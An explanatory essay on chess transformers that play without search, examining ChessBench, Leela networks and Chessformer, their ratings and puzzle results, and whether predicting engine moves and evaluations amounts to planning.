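# Strong play from models trained only to predict expert moves and evaluations

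## The claim that good prediction brings planning, and why chess tests it

People have written chess programs since the 1950s, and nearly all the strong ones have worked by search. The program generates its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies and so on, then plays the move with the best outcome it found. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997 (*Chess and Informatics*, chronology), used search. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict something about a position, such as how a strong engine would evaluate it or which move a human would choose, and used those predictions to pick moves without any search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes a network of this kind that plays fast online games against humans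 at grandmaster level.

Chess models trained only to predict expert moves and evaluations bear on a debate that extends well beyond chess. Some people argue that a system that predicts well enough must also be able to plan, because predicting a skilled player's move requires working out what that player works out. Others answer that predicting is different from choosing, and that no amount of predicting will make a system able to choose.

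### From compression to intelligence

An older version of the argument is behind a contest that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter set up in 2006 for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia without losing any characters. The extract is now 1 GB long. The prize fund is nominally €500,000, and anyone who beats the record by a given percentage receives that percentage of the fund. In September 2024 Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed the text to 110,793,128 bytes, about a ninth of its original size, and earned €7,950, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*. The total includes the size of the decompression program, so contestants cannot hide the text inside the program.

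Hutter pays for this because he regards compression as a measure of intelligence, for reasons he gives in the questions and answers of the Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*. The first step of his argument is mathematics that nobody disputes. Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. If the predictor gave probability *p* to what came next, the coder uses about −log₂ *p* bits to record it, so an outcome with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three. The average number of bits is the predictor's log loss, so a lower log loss means a shorter file, whether the file contains chess games or Wikipedia. For chess, log loss in bits per move is the number of bits an ideal compressor would need for each move, leaving out the size of the predictor itself, which Hutter counts and most machine-learning researchers do not.

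The second step is that good prediction requires understanding. Hutter illustrates this with a Wikipedia passage about markup languages from which he has removed twelve words. A reader who knows no English can fill a few gaps by matching patterns. Someone who knows English can fill more, though one gap also requires the idea of counting, and the last few require some knowledge of the subject. Each gain in understanding makes the missing words easier to predict, so the passage can be compressed into a smaller file.

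Hutter writes that predicting the environment well is "key for being able to act well", but he does not claim that it is enough. In the same answer, he uses sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions to get the best results over time, to explain how an agent would exploit its predictions. On his account, then, the compressor supplies only the predictions, and the agent also needs a way to choose actions.

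### The objection and the reply

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error), thinks that training a model only to predict leaves out the important ingredient. Large language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that people wrote. In an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called this mimicry and said it was "not about figuring out what to do". He argued that such a model can predict what a person would say, which is different from predicting what will happen. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was itself a goal, Sutton replied that it could not be one, because the tokens arrive whatever the model predicts and its predictions change nothing in the world.

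Chess weakens part of Sutton's objection. He complains that a language model has no standard for the right thing to say, but a chess move can be judged by whether it helps to win the game. He also distinguishes mathematics from the physical world, as something closer to ordinary planning, and chess seems to belong with mathematics. So a strong chess model that plays without search would not refute his view of learning from experience, though it would still count against the broader idea that prediction and choice are always separate.

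The best-known reply comes from Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. In March 2023 Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could surpass human performance, and Sutskever thought it could. He argued that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token", which for human text includes people's thoughts and ideas. He thought a good enough predictor could then extrapolate to a person wiser and more capable than anyone in its data. In a conversation that same month with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he made the argument in Hutter's terms, saying that a network that compresses text really well learns some representation of the process that produced the text.

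Sutskever hedged his claim, saying that the extrapolation works to "a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely, if the network is "smart enough" to begin with. That last condition matters because the dispute is about whether training on prediction produces a network that smart.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, took the reply further by arguing that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being that person. For example, anyone can multiply pairs of primes and write a list in which each line gives the product and then the two primes, but a predictor that is given the product first has to factor it. Similarly, a predictor has to work out which mistake a person is about to make, while the person simply makes it. Yudkowsky also pointed out that people spend hours crafting text that a network has to predict in a fixed number of internal steps.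 Chess offers a close parallel, because an engine may examine a huge number of positions before it moves, while a network that predicts the move gets one pass through its layers.

This looks right as an account of what the training task *demands*. Readers who commented under the essay mostly accepted that training on text prediction goes on rewarding ability beyond the human level, but several did not accept anything stronger. One conceded that you can infer little from the lowest possible loss on a task about the loss a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky's own example supports this, since he says outright that GPT will not factor large numbers.

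There is a second gap, which I think gets less attention than it deserves.

Strictly, a predictor only has to reach the expert's answer, though the reply claims that it must also compute what the expert computes. Yudkowsky himself expects the methods to differ, and says it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do. In chess, a method that needs less computation might be to recognise features that usually accompany strong moves. Calling a network a "predictor" does not establish which method it uses. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that inferring a system's nature from its training task confuses levels, since at one level people are also predictors of what they will sense next.

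Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, gives a chess version of this reply. If you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move. This is plainly true, but it requires exact prediction. The same article describes a forecaster who knows nothing about chess and gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated because moves with a forecast of 5% happen 5% of the time. Yet a player who picked moves at random from them, which the article calls RandomBlue, would lose quickly. Real networks fall somewhere between RandomBlue and perfect prediction, and we cannot work out by logic alone how well a network will play at a given level of accuracy.

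It helps to break the reply into three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. A predictor can play strongly in the kinds of position it knows from its training data.
2. A predictor can outplay the players it learned from.
3. Good prediction as such brings a general ability to plan, meaning an ability to work out the consequences of moves and to choose by them, even where familiar patterns mislead.

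Strong play does not by itself show that a network plans. A network could play well in ordinary positions through pattern recognition alone. It could also outplay the players it learned from without planning. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks that outperform every player in their data, and they attribute this to the players' individual mistakes averaging out. The claim is also that prediction as such brings planning. If a network learned from the evaluations of an engine that searches, its play may be partly due to the engine's search.

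### Search, values and policies

Suppose White can either grab a pawn or make a quiet defensive move. If White grabs the pawn, Black has a strong reply that cuts White's chance of winning to 0.2 and a weak reply that raises it to 0.9. If White makes the quiet move, Black's two replies leave that chance at 0.5 or 0.6.

Explicit search means generating these future positions and comparing them before choosing a move. Minimax search assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. Black would answer the pawn grab with the strong reply, so the grab is worth 0.2. The quiet move is worth 0.5, so White plays it. Real programs search many moves deep and use an evaluation function to estimate the chances in the positions where they stop. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine when Ruoss and colleagues wrote, is a minimax program with a small neural network for evaluation. It also uses alpha-beta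 pruning, which skips lines that cannot change the choice. Once the search has found that the quiet move is worth 0.5 and that one reply to the pawn grab leaves White at 0.2, it can skip Black's other reply.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible moves and explores the promising ones most. It repeats the same steps hundreds or thousands of times. Starting from the current position, it follows moves through the tree, preferring those that have scored well or have hardly been tried, and adds a new position at the end. It then estimates the chances in that position, these days with a neural network, and updates the average score of every move along the way. The program usually plays the most visited move. AlphaZero, from DeepMind, and the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero both work this way.

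An action value, *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the estimated chance of winning after move *a* in position *s*. In the example, it is 0.2 for the pawn grab and 0.5 for the quiet move. The state value, *V*(*s*), is the estimated chance of winning from position *s*. With best play, it equals the highest action value, so *V*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) = 0.5.

A policy gives each legal move a probability. Suppose that 80% of beginners grab a pawn and the other 20% play a quiet move, which is better. The policy that predicts beginners best gives the grab 0.8 and the quiet move 0.2, for an average log loss of 0.72 bits. A coin flip would have a loss of 1 bit, and a policy with the two probabilities swapped would have a loss of 1.92 bits. The policy that best predicts the players therefore favours the worse move, which is a simple case of Sutton's objection.

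With other prediction targets, though, there is almost no gap between predicting and choosing. If the network predicts the move that a strong engine would pick, it can play the move it rates most probable, which is a good move if the prediction is right. (Training a network to predict a player's or an engine's chosen move is called behavioural cloning.) If it predicts action values, it can play the move with the highest value. A player that chooses in either way is called a searchless player. The term also covers a player that tries each legal move and compares the state values of the resulting positions, since that looks only one move ahead. The phrase "amortized planning" in the title of Ruoss and colleagues' paper refers to the hope that the network can directly output what a search would have found, so that the computation is done before the game instead of during it.

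### Why chess suits the test

A network that had simply memorised good moves would prove nothing about planning. But Zhang and colleagues note that after about move 15, a training set is very unlikely to cover the positions that players reach. Ruoss and colleagues measured the overlap for their largest training set, which held about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess server. When they drew test games from a different month, 14.7% of the test positions also appeared in the training set, most of them from the first few moves. For a separate set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the overlap was 1.33%.

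These figures rule out plain lookup but not something close to it, because a position counts as new even if only one pawn stands on a different square, and the best move is often the same as in the position it resembles. Novelty in this sense is enough to make the claim about familiar kinds of position interesting. Testing the claim about planning requires harder cases, in which the position looks familiar but the familiar move loses.

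The other attraction is that strength in chess is measurable. Engines can grade single moves, and results between players yield an Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two ratings fixes the expected score. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by *d* points, the expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. Equal ratings give 0.5. Lichess uses a related system, Glicko-2, which also attaches a margin of error to each rating.

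Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected through games with one another. A rating of 2300 from a tournament between programs can reflect a quite different strength from a rating of 2300 earned online against people. Ruoss and colleagues warn against comparing their own tournament ratings directly with those from Lichess.

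## Predicting engine evaluations and playing the best-rated move

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of what Stockfish finds by searching could be learned by a network that outputs its answer directly. They had Stockfish score every legal move in hundreds of millions of positions, trained a network to predict those scores, and had it play whichever legal move it rated highest. They trained the network only on positions, moves and scores, without giving it the rules of chess or any advice on strategy.

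### ChessBench

The roughly 530 million distinct positions come from 10 million Lichess games that people played in February 2023. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each position to estimate its state value, and another 50 milliseconds on each legal move to estimate its action value. Positions have about 29 legal moves on average, so this produced 15.3 billion action values. Running the evaluations one after another would have taken 8,864 days, or about 24 years. The researchers released the collection as ChessBench, along with a test set from 1,000 games played the following month.

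The human games serve only as a source of positions. The labels do not record which move the human chose or who won, so positions from beginners' games are labeled the same way as positions from masters' games. Because Stockfish scored every legal move, most of the data concerns bad moves, which would be rare in a collection of strong players' moves.

Stockfish reports its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means that the side to move is better by roughly the value of one pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these scores with a formula that Lichess publishes:

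win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

For +100, the exponential is about 0.692, so the win percentage is 100/1.692, or 59%. For +300, the exponential is about 0.331 and the result is 75%. A level position gives 50%. The curve flattens as the advantage grows, so the first three extra pawns add 25 percentage points and the next three add only 15. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it gives the number of moves to mate instead of a score, and the researchers recorded all such cases as 100%. The "win percentage" is a rescaled engine score and was not calculated from game results.

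### Turning values into classes

Ruoss and colleagues divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.78 percentage points wide, and had the network output a probability for every bin rather than a single percentage. This turns the task into classification, which is also how language models learn to predict the next token.

Simple classification has a drawback here, because it treats a prediction that is one bin off as no better than one that is 100 bins off. The remedy is a smoothed loss called HL-Gauss, which Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, recommend for training networks to predict values. It places a bell curve over Stockfish's value, with a standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths, and gives each bin the area of the curve above it:

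*qᵢ* = *F*(upper edge of bin *i*) − *F*(lower edge of bin *i*),

where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve. If the value falls in the middle of a bin, that bin gets about 49.5% of the probability, its two neighbours get 23% each and the next two get 2% each. (The paper by Ruoss and colleagues prints the standard deviation as 0.75/*K* ≈ 0.05, where *K* is the number of bins, but with 128 bins it comes to about 0.006.) For a position *s* and a move *a*, the network then minimises

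−Σᵢ *qᵢ* log *P*(*i* | *s*, *a*),

which is the log loss averaged over the smoothed label.

The gain from smoothing looks modest in small networks. In a test with a 9-million-parameter network, smoothing raised puzzle accuracy from 80.6% to 82.0% but did not change how often the network chose Stockfish's top move. Farebrother and colleagues found a larger gain at full size. With unsmoothed labels, the largest network solved more puzzles than AlphaZero's networks do without search, and smoothing brought it nearly level with AlphaZero using search.

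That largest network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with 270 million parameters in 16 layers. Its input is a position written as 77 characters, which give the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, the castling rights and a few other details. One more token identifies the move to be scored. The input does not include the earlier moves of the game. Training took 10 million steps of 4,096 examples each, or 2.67 passes through the data.

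### Three ways to pick a move

Ruoss and colleagues compared three prediction targets, and each leads to a different way of choosing a move.

A network that predicts **action values** runs once for each legal move. The program then plays the move with the highest expected value:

*â*(*s*) = arg maxₐ Σᵢ *zᵢ* · *P*(*i* | *s*, *a*)

Here *zᵢ* is the win percentage that bin *i* stands for, and arg maxₐ means "the move *a* that makes the following sum largest". The program never generates the position after the move, so if the prediction depends on that position, the network has to compute it in its layers.

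This player does need a list of legal moves. When the researchers let an action-value network choose among all 1,968 moves that chess notation allows, its top-rated move was legal in only 0.5% of test positions. Stockfish scores only legal moves, so training never corrected the network's estimates for illegal ones.

A network that predicts **state values** looks at positions and not at moves, so the program has to apply the rules of chess. It makes each legal move in turn to get the resulting position, *T*(*s*, *a*), and runs the network on that. Since it is now the opponent's turn, the best move is the one that leaves the opponent worst off:

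*â*(*s*) = arg minₐ Σᵢ *zᵢ* · *P*(*i* | *T*(*s*, *a*))

In the earlier example, the pawn grab leaves Black with a 0.8 chance of winning and the quiet move leaves Black with 0.5, so White plays the quiet move.

With **behavioural cloning**, the label is simply Stockfish's preferred move *a\**, and the loss is −log *P*(*a\** | *s*). The network runs once per position, and the program plays the most probable legal move:

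*â*(*s*) = arg maxₐ *P*(*a* | *s*)

This policy needs the least compute at play time, but its training data contains the least information. The network learns which move Stockfish rated best, and not whether the second-best move was almost as good or lost at once. Unlike the action-value network, it learns which moves are legal, because its labels are always legal moves. The move it ranked highest among all 1,968 possible moves was legal in 99.5% of test positions.

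None of these three kinds of program generates the opponent's replies, which is where search in chess really begins. A searchless player can give up a piece to win it back two moves later only if the network's estimate for the first move already reflects the recovery.

The researchers chose action values for their main networks because the action-value policy played best when all three policies learned from the same games. But it had about 29 labels per position, compared with one for the others, and the state-value policy was just as strong when the numbers of examples were equal.

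### How strong the networks are

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament among their networks, Stockfish, and several versions of AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. Each pair played 400 games from a range of standard openings, for a total of 22,000 games. They also had some of the players compete against other programs on Lichess, and tested all the players on 10,000 Lichess puzzles with difficulty ratings from 399 to 2867. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the solution.

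| Player | Looks ahead in play | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating against bots | Puzzle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9M parameters | no | 2025 | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136M parameters | no | 2259 | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270M parameters | no | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | no | 1777 | – | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | one move | 1992 | – | 82.0% |
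| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 2470 | – | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | no | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values only | one move | 2418 | 2318 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 simulations | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |

The largest network, with 270M parameters, has the same rating, 2299, in two columns because one was copied from the other. The researchers had to fix one player's tournament rating, so they gave this network the rating it had earned against bots on Lichess.

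On puzzles, the 270M network came within 0.2 percentage points of AlphaZero with search, even though it evaluates each position afresh and so has to find every move of a solution separately. It did less well in games, where AlphaZero with search finished 171 Elo points ahead of it and the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data finished about 410 ahead. With a gap of 410 Elo points, the weaker player is expected to score about 9 points in 100 games.

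Increasing the network's size from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised its tournament rating by 234 points and halved the share of unsolved puzzles, from 11.1% to 5.5%. Doubling the size from there added only 40 points. More training data also helped. With 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, getting better on the training positions and worse on new ones. The overfitting stopped with 100,000 games, and with a million games puzzle accuracy rose again for networks of every size.

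The ranking of the two larger networks is less clear, because the results vary with the opponents. On Lichess, the largest network was rated 143 points above the middle-sized one, which was only 102 points above the smallest. Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, tested the same three networks against Stockfish 17.1 with its strength limited to a nominal 2000, and obtained ratings of 2403, 2584 and 2505, from smallest to largest. All three are at least 200 points higher than in the original tournament. The middle-sized network's lead deserves little weight, because ratings of 2505 and 2584 correspond to scores of about 95% and 97% against an opponent rated 2000, a difference of less than two points in 100 games. The 9M network was the weakest of the three in every test, but its rating ranged from 2025 to 2403 depending on the opponents.

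### Whether memorisation explains it

The puzzle results show that the 270M network's strong play does not depend on having already seen most of the positions it faces, although it trained on half a billion. Only 1.33% of the puzzles overlap with its training data. Even if it solved all of those from memory, it still solved more than 95% of the rest, whose starting positions it had never seen.

The overlap is larger for positions from ordinary games, at 14.7%, but the conclusion is the same. A 9M network trained on a tenth of the games picked Stockfish's top move in 63% of the test positions. Even if we assume that it had memorized the answer in all of the 14.7%, it was still right in roughly 57% of the others, with about 30 legal moves to choose from.

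The largest network is also too small to store its training data as a lookup table, because the training set has about 57 action values for every parameter. The network could hold that many only by compressing them, and Hutter argues that compression requires finding regularities in the data.

An experiment with the training data suggests that the network doesn't get its good positions just by memorizing openings. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates, so the starting position appears in the data once instead of 10 million times, and a network is trained on it only a handful of times. When they restored the duplicates, so that common openings appeared as often as they do in real games, the puzzle accuracy of a 9M network fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

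So the networks generalise, at least to new positions from the kinds of games that people play. This supports the claim that a predictor can play strongly in the kinds of position it knows from training. Ruoss and colleagues go further and write that an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based *algorithm* for estimating values can be distilled into a transformer. Their results show only that a transformer can approximate the algorithm's outputs. Accuracy on new positions can't settle whether the network runs something like a search or recognises features that indicate a position's value, since either could produce it.

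### The dispute over "grandmaster level"

The 270M network's third rating is 2895, which it reached on Lichess in blitz games against only humans. In blitz, each player has just a few minutes for the whole game. Ruoss and colleagues describe this rating as grandmaster level. Players earn the grandmaster title, the highest that the international chess federation awards, in slow games over the board.

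However, the same network was rated 2299 against bots, almost 600 points below its rating against humans. If both ratings were on one scale, a player with the higher rating would be expected to score 97% against a player with the lower one, yet both ratings belong to the same network. The samples are not large, with 174 games against humans and 228 in the mostly-bot pool. But Badanin puts the margin of error for a 200-game match at about 50 points either way, so luck does not explain the gap.

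Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, people resign when they are losing badly, while bots play on, and the network was unreliable at finishing won games even though the researchers used Stockfish to help it choose among clearly winning moves. Second, the two ratings come from separate pools, and too few people on Lichess play against bots to keep the ratings comparable. Third, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which a bot punishes and a human may miss.

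Chess masters recruited to study the network's games found support for the last of these. They described an aggressive player that often sacrifices material and likes to set its opponents difficult problems. This style worked very well against humans. In one game the network gave up a piece to expose the enemy king. The sacrifice was unsound according to Stockfish, but the opponent failed to find the refutation and blundered six moves later. Most of the network's losses to bots could be explained by a single tactical error. In a game the masters singled out, the network, playing Black, captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop and missed a reply that a short search would have found. White pushed a pawn from g3 to g4, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the white queen to take it.

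In another game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and then rated Black as better, while Stockfish rated White as better. One move later, the network's evaluation also favored White, so it could evaluate the position correctly once it was on the board but not one move ahead.

How well the label fits depends on which explanation is right. If the two pools' ratings are simply out of line, 2895 may be a fair measure of how the network does against people. If the gap arises because humans resign before the network has to convert its advantage and fail to punish its mistakes, 2895 overstates how well it plays. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to separate the explanations, and they say that the question does not affect their main claims. Testing a conventional engine in both pools could help separate them. If its rating were also 600 points higher against humans, the difference between the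 pools would explain the gap. But the researchers tested only their largest network against humans, so they cannot make this comparison.

Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, object to the label "grandmaster" for a different reason. They call the best searchless networks "master" instead because they think "grandmaster" goes beyond the evidence. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls. The networks would probably do worse against humans in slow games, because a human plays much better with two hours to think than with three minutes, while a searchless network cannot use the extra time.

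One other known result against a human comes from *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). The paper applies the "grandmaster-level" label to BT4, a more recent Leela network, and reports that BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100 while picking its moves from a single pass. Five games are weak evidence of grandmaster strength. By the Elo formula, ignoring draws, a player rated 2300 would win five straight games against a 2100 player about one time in four, and a player rated 2500 would do so about six times in ten.

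Miłosz and his co-authors have the stronger argument. "Grandmaster-level results in online blitz against humans" describes what Ruoss and colleagues measured, but "grandmaster-level" alone suggests a player that could compete with grandmasters under the conditions in which they earn the title, and no one has tested that. For the question of whether prediction brings planning, the label matters less than the difference in the network's results across opponents. It did best against people with little time to calculate and worst against programs that calculate all the time.

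### Stronger networks since

Even in the original tournament, Leela's network was a stronger searchless player than the 270M network, finishing 119 points ahead when it chose moves by evaluating the positions one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues note that the comparison is not quite fair, because Leela's networks see the history of the game and learn from games the engine plays against itself. The Leela developers had already published their own comparison, *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), which used Lichess puzzles.

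Later improvements came mostly from changing how the network represents the board. A transformer combines information from different parts of its input, so it needs some way to represent where those parts are relative to one another. The DeepMind networks receive a chess position as a string of characters and learn a separate encoding for each place in the string. The encoding identifies the square that a character describes, but nothing in the design directly represents how two squares are related. The network has to learn, for example, that a bishop can travel between opposite corners of the board in one move.

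Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, gave their network 64 tokens, one for each square, and let it learn how every pair of squares is related. They trained it on 500 million games that Leela played against itself. In 1,000-game matches against DeepMind's 270M network, whose rating they fixed at 2299, their 240M network was rated 2347 when it picked its most probable move and 2385 when it chose by value. When it picks its most probable move, it needs about 30 times less computation per move than DeepMind's network.

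Monroe and Chalmers also found positions that their network evaluated more accurately than Stockfish did. In one, from a game between Leela and Stockfish, the losing side could still build a fortress, a defensive set-up that the opponent cannot break. The network put a 92.8% probability on the only move that draws and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still evaluated the other side as winning by the equivalent of seven pawns. They picked this example because it is striking, so it doesn't show how often the network does better, but it does show that a network without search can evaluate some positions better than an engine with search. A fortress is hard to find by calculation, because each line of play continues without any decisive change, and much easier to recognise as a pattern.

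*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the design again by representing the board's geometry in a way that adapts to the position. Its network, Leela-CF, has 191 million parameters. It was trained on games that a searching version of Leela played against itself, and learned to predict how much of the search went to each move and who won. The researchers ran a tournament under nearly the same conditions as DeepMind's, again fixing the 270M network's rating at 2299.

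| Player | How it picks a move | Rating | Puzzle accuracy | Billion operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela-CF | best value one move ahead | 2466 | 97.2% | 152 |
| Leela-CF | most probable move | 2374 | 93.5% | 7.6 |
| DeepMind network, 270M | best action value | 2299 | 94.2% | 427 |
| Older Leela convolutional network | best value one move ahead | 2168 | 92.5% | 249 |
| Older Leela convolutional network | most probable move | 2096 | 82.1% | 12.5 |

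At 2466, Leela-CF should score about 72% against the DeepMind network. The player in the second row is more interesting for the argument about planning. The DeepMind network scores some 30 moves separately, and the program then compares them, so one could say that part of the choosing happens outside the network. Leela-CF reaches 2374 with a single pass, so any comparison of moves has to happen inside the network.

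This tournament's results call for caution because the margins of error are about 36 points either way and the ranking differs from the one in the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held. In this tournament, the older Leela network finished well below the DeepMind network. It is a convolutional network, a type that processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods of squares. In the tournament that Ruoss and colleagues held, a convolutional Leela network that also chose by value finished well above the DeepMind network, at 2418. The two Leela networks may not be the same, and the conditions were not identical, but a difference of 250 points between networks of the same type from the same project suggests that such rankings depend a good deal on the details.

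Ratings from unconnected pools are even harder to compare. Badanin lists a rating of 2697 for Queen, a 2026 system that combines a chess network with a language model. This is much higher than Leela-CF's rating, but nobody can tell whether Queen is much stronger unless the two play the same opponents.

Miłosz and colleagues started from Leela-CF's released network and tested whether it could improve by learning from games against itself, played without search. They reasoned that a network trained to imitate a search has learned to do well in the positions a searching player reaches, with a search to correct it, and that playing without search is a different task. After about 2,000 training steps, their best version had gained 17 points. It played 1,000 games against the original, winning 361, drawing 318 and losing 321. The researchers call the gain modest and warn that picking the best of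 many training runs probably inflates it. The gain is not evidence about prediction, because it came from reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Sutton says mere prediction leaves out.

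## How much of the strength comes from the search behind the labels

Every network in the previous section learned from Stockfish, Leela or AlphaZero, all of which search. A sceptic can therefore accept that these networks play well and still deny that prediction taught them to plan. On this view, an engine did the planning before training by working through the variations, and the network only learned to reproduce the results.

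The search behind the labels is probably the best objection to using the engine-label results as evidence about prediction, but the objection combines two claims. The first is that the network needed a planner to learn from, and the second is that it does no planning of its own when it plays. The first could be true even if the second is false. A pupil who learns long division from worked answers needs someone to have worked them out, but may still learn to divide.

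### What the oracle put in

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish as the oracle, the stronger engine that supplies the training labels. They counted 8,864 days of Stockfish time, which comes to about 1.5 seconds of search for a typical position. The 270M network takes 57 milliseconds on average to choose a move, about 1/27 of that time. If we count only time and ignore training and the difference in hardware, the network would have to choose some 520 million moves to save as much time as the labelling took.

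In the DeepMind tournament, the Stockfish oracle was rated 2711 and its best student 2299. The oracle solved 99.8% of the puzzles and the student 95.4%, so the student failed 23 times as many. The labelling procedure weakened Stockfish by making it spend as long on hopeless moves as on promising ones. When it could divide the same 1.5 seconds per position as it normally does, its rating rose to 2935.

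A student that predicted every label perfectly would pick the oracle's moves, apart from ties, and would play exactly as well as the oracle. Ruoss and colleagues make a similar point in a statement about the social impact of their work, writing that supervised training of this kind needs a strong oracle to begin with and "is unlikely to significantly outperform the oracle". They mean this as reassurance, since it limits how far the method could produce unexpected new abilities. They also concede a good deal to the sceptic by treating the oracle's strength as a rough ceiling on the student's. Their networks do not test that ceiling, as the best is still 412 points below it.

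The oracle's search also depends on a trained predictor, though, so the division of labour between oracle and student is not clear-cut. Stockfish's evaluation network learned from the value estimates of an earlier Stockfish, which relied on chess heuristics that people had written.

### Giving the oracle more time

If the student's strength came from the search behind the labels, one might expect more search to produce a better student. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with a small network of 9 million parameters and positions from a million games. They labelled the positions four times, each time with a different time limit per move, and trained a separate network on each set of labels.

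| Stockfish's time per move | Student's puzzle accuracy | Student picks Stockfish's top move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 seconds | 84.0% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 seconds | 85.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 seconds | 84.3% | 62.6% |
| 0.5 seconds | 83.3% | 63.0% |

Searching ten times longer for each label did not improve the network's puzzle accuracy. The small differences between the rows mean little, because the test used only 1,000 puzzles and each figure has a standard error of more than one percentage point. The last column rises slightly, but each network was tested on labels made with the same time limit as its training labels, so the test targets changed too. The rise may only reflect more consistent labels from longer searches.

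The search behind the labels may still matter. Even at the shortest time limit, 50 milliseconds, the labels came from an engine far stronger than the network, and a network that cannot learn everything in those labels would gain little from better ones. The result may also be specific to small networks, since the researchers did not repeat the test with the 270M network or measure playing strength. The most informative test would have set the time limit to zero, taking labels straight from Stockfish's evaluation function, but they did not try any limit below 50 milliseconds.

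### Leela's policy is also a predictor of search

The objection also applies to Leela's networks. No outside engine labels their positions, but their training depends on search at least as heavily. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek explain in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) that the policy learns to predict what share of the visits in Leela's Monte Carlo tree search went to each legal move.

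The visit shares carry information that the network did not have when the search began. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest score according to a rule that Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives as

score(*a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found after move *a*, *P* is the probability the network's policy gave the move, *N*(*s*) and *N*(*s*, *a*) are the numbers of visits to the position and to the move, and *c* is a constant, 1.5 in Braun's program. The second term is large for moves that have a high policy probability and few visits. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice of move gradually depends more on the search results and less on the policy.

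Suppose the policy gives the pawn grab 0.7 and the quiet move 0.3. After 25 visits to the position, the search has tried the grab 15 times, with an average result of 0.3, and the quiet move 9 times, with an average of 0.5. (These averages are winning chances from 0 to 1, whereas Braun's program uses the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.) The grab's score is 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.7 × 5/16, or about 0.63. The quiet move's score is 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 × 5/10, or about 0.73, so the search tries the quiet move next. By 400 visits, with the averages at 0.2 and 0.5, the search will have tried the grab roughly 63 times and the quiet move roughly 336 times under this rule.

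The training target is then 16% for the grab and 84% for the quiet move, where the network had said 70% and 30%. Training lowers the log loss

−Σₐ π(*a*) log *P*(*s*, *a*),

where π(*a*) is the move's share of the visits. The old policy has a loss of 1.54 bits on this position, and a policy that matched the target would have 0.63 bits. As the policy moves towards the target, the network comes to prefer at first sight a move that previously took a search to find.

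AlphaZero repeats this process. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which find better moves because they start from better initial predictions. The results become the next training targets. Monroe and colleagues describe this as a model that keeps generating stronger oracles, each a version of itself with search, and learning from them. The rough ceiling that Ruoss and colleagues describe still applies within each round, but it rises between rounds.

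Training does not require outside chess expertise. Braun trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from random weights in 2.5 days, on one machine with eight graphics processors that cost $43.20 to rent. The only sources of information were the rules and the results of 3.25 million games that the program played against itself. But Braun estimates that those games took about 100 billion search simulations.

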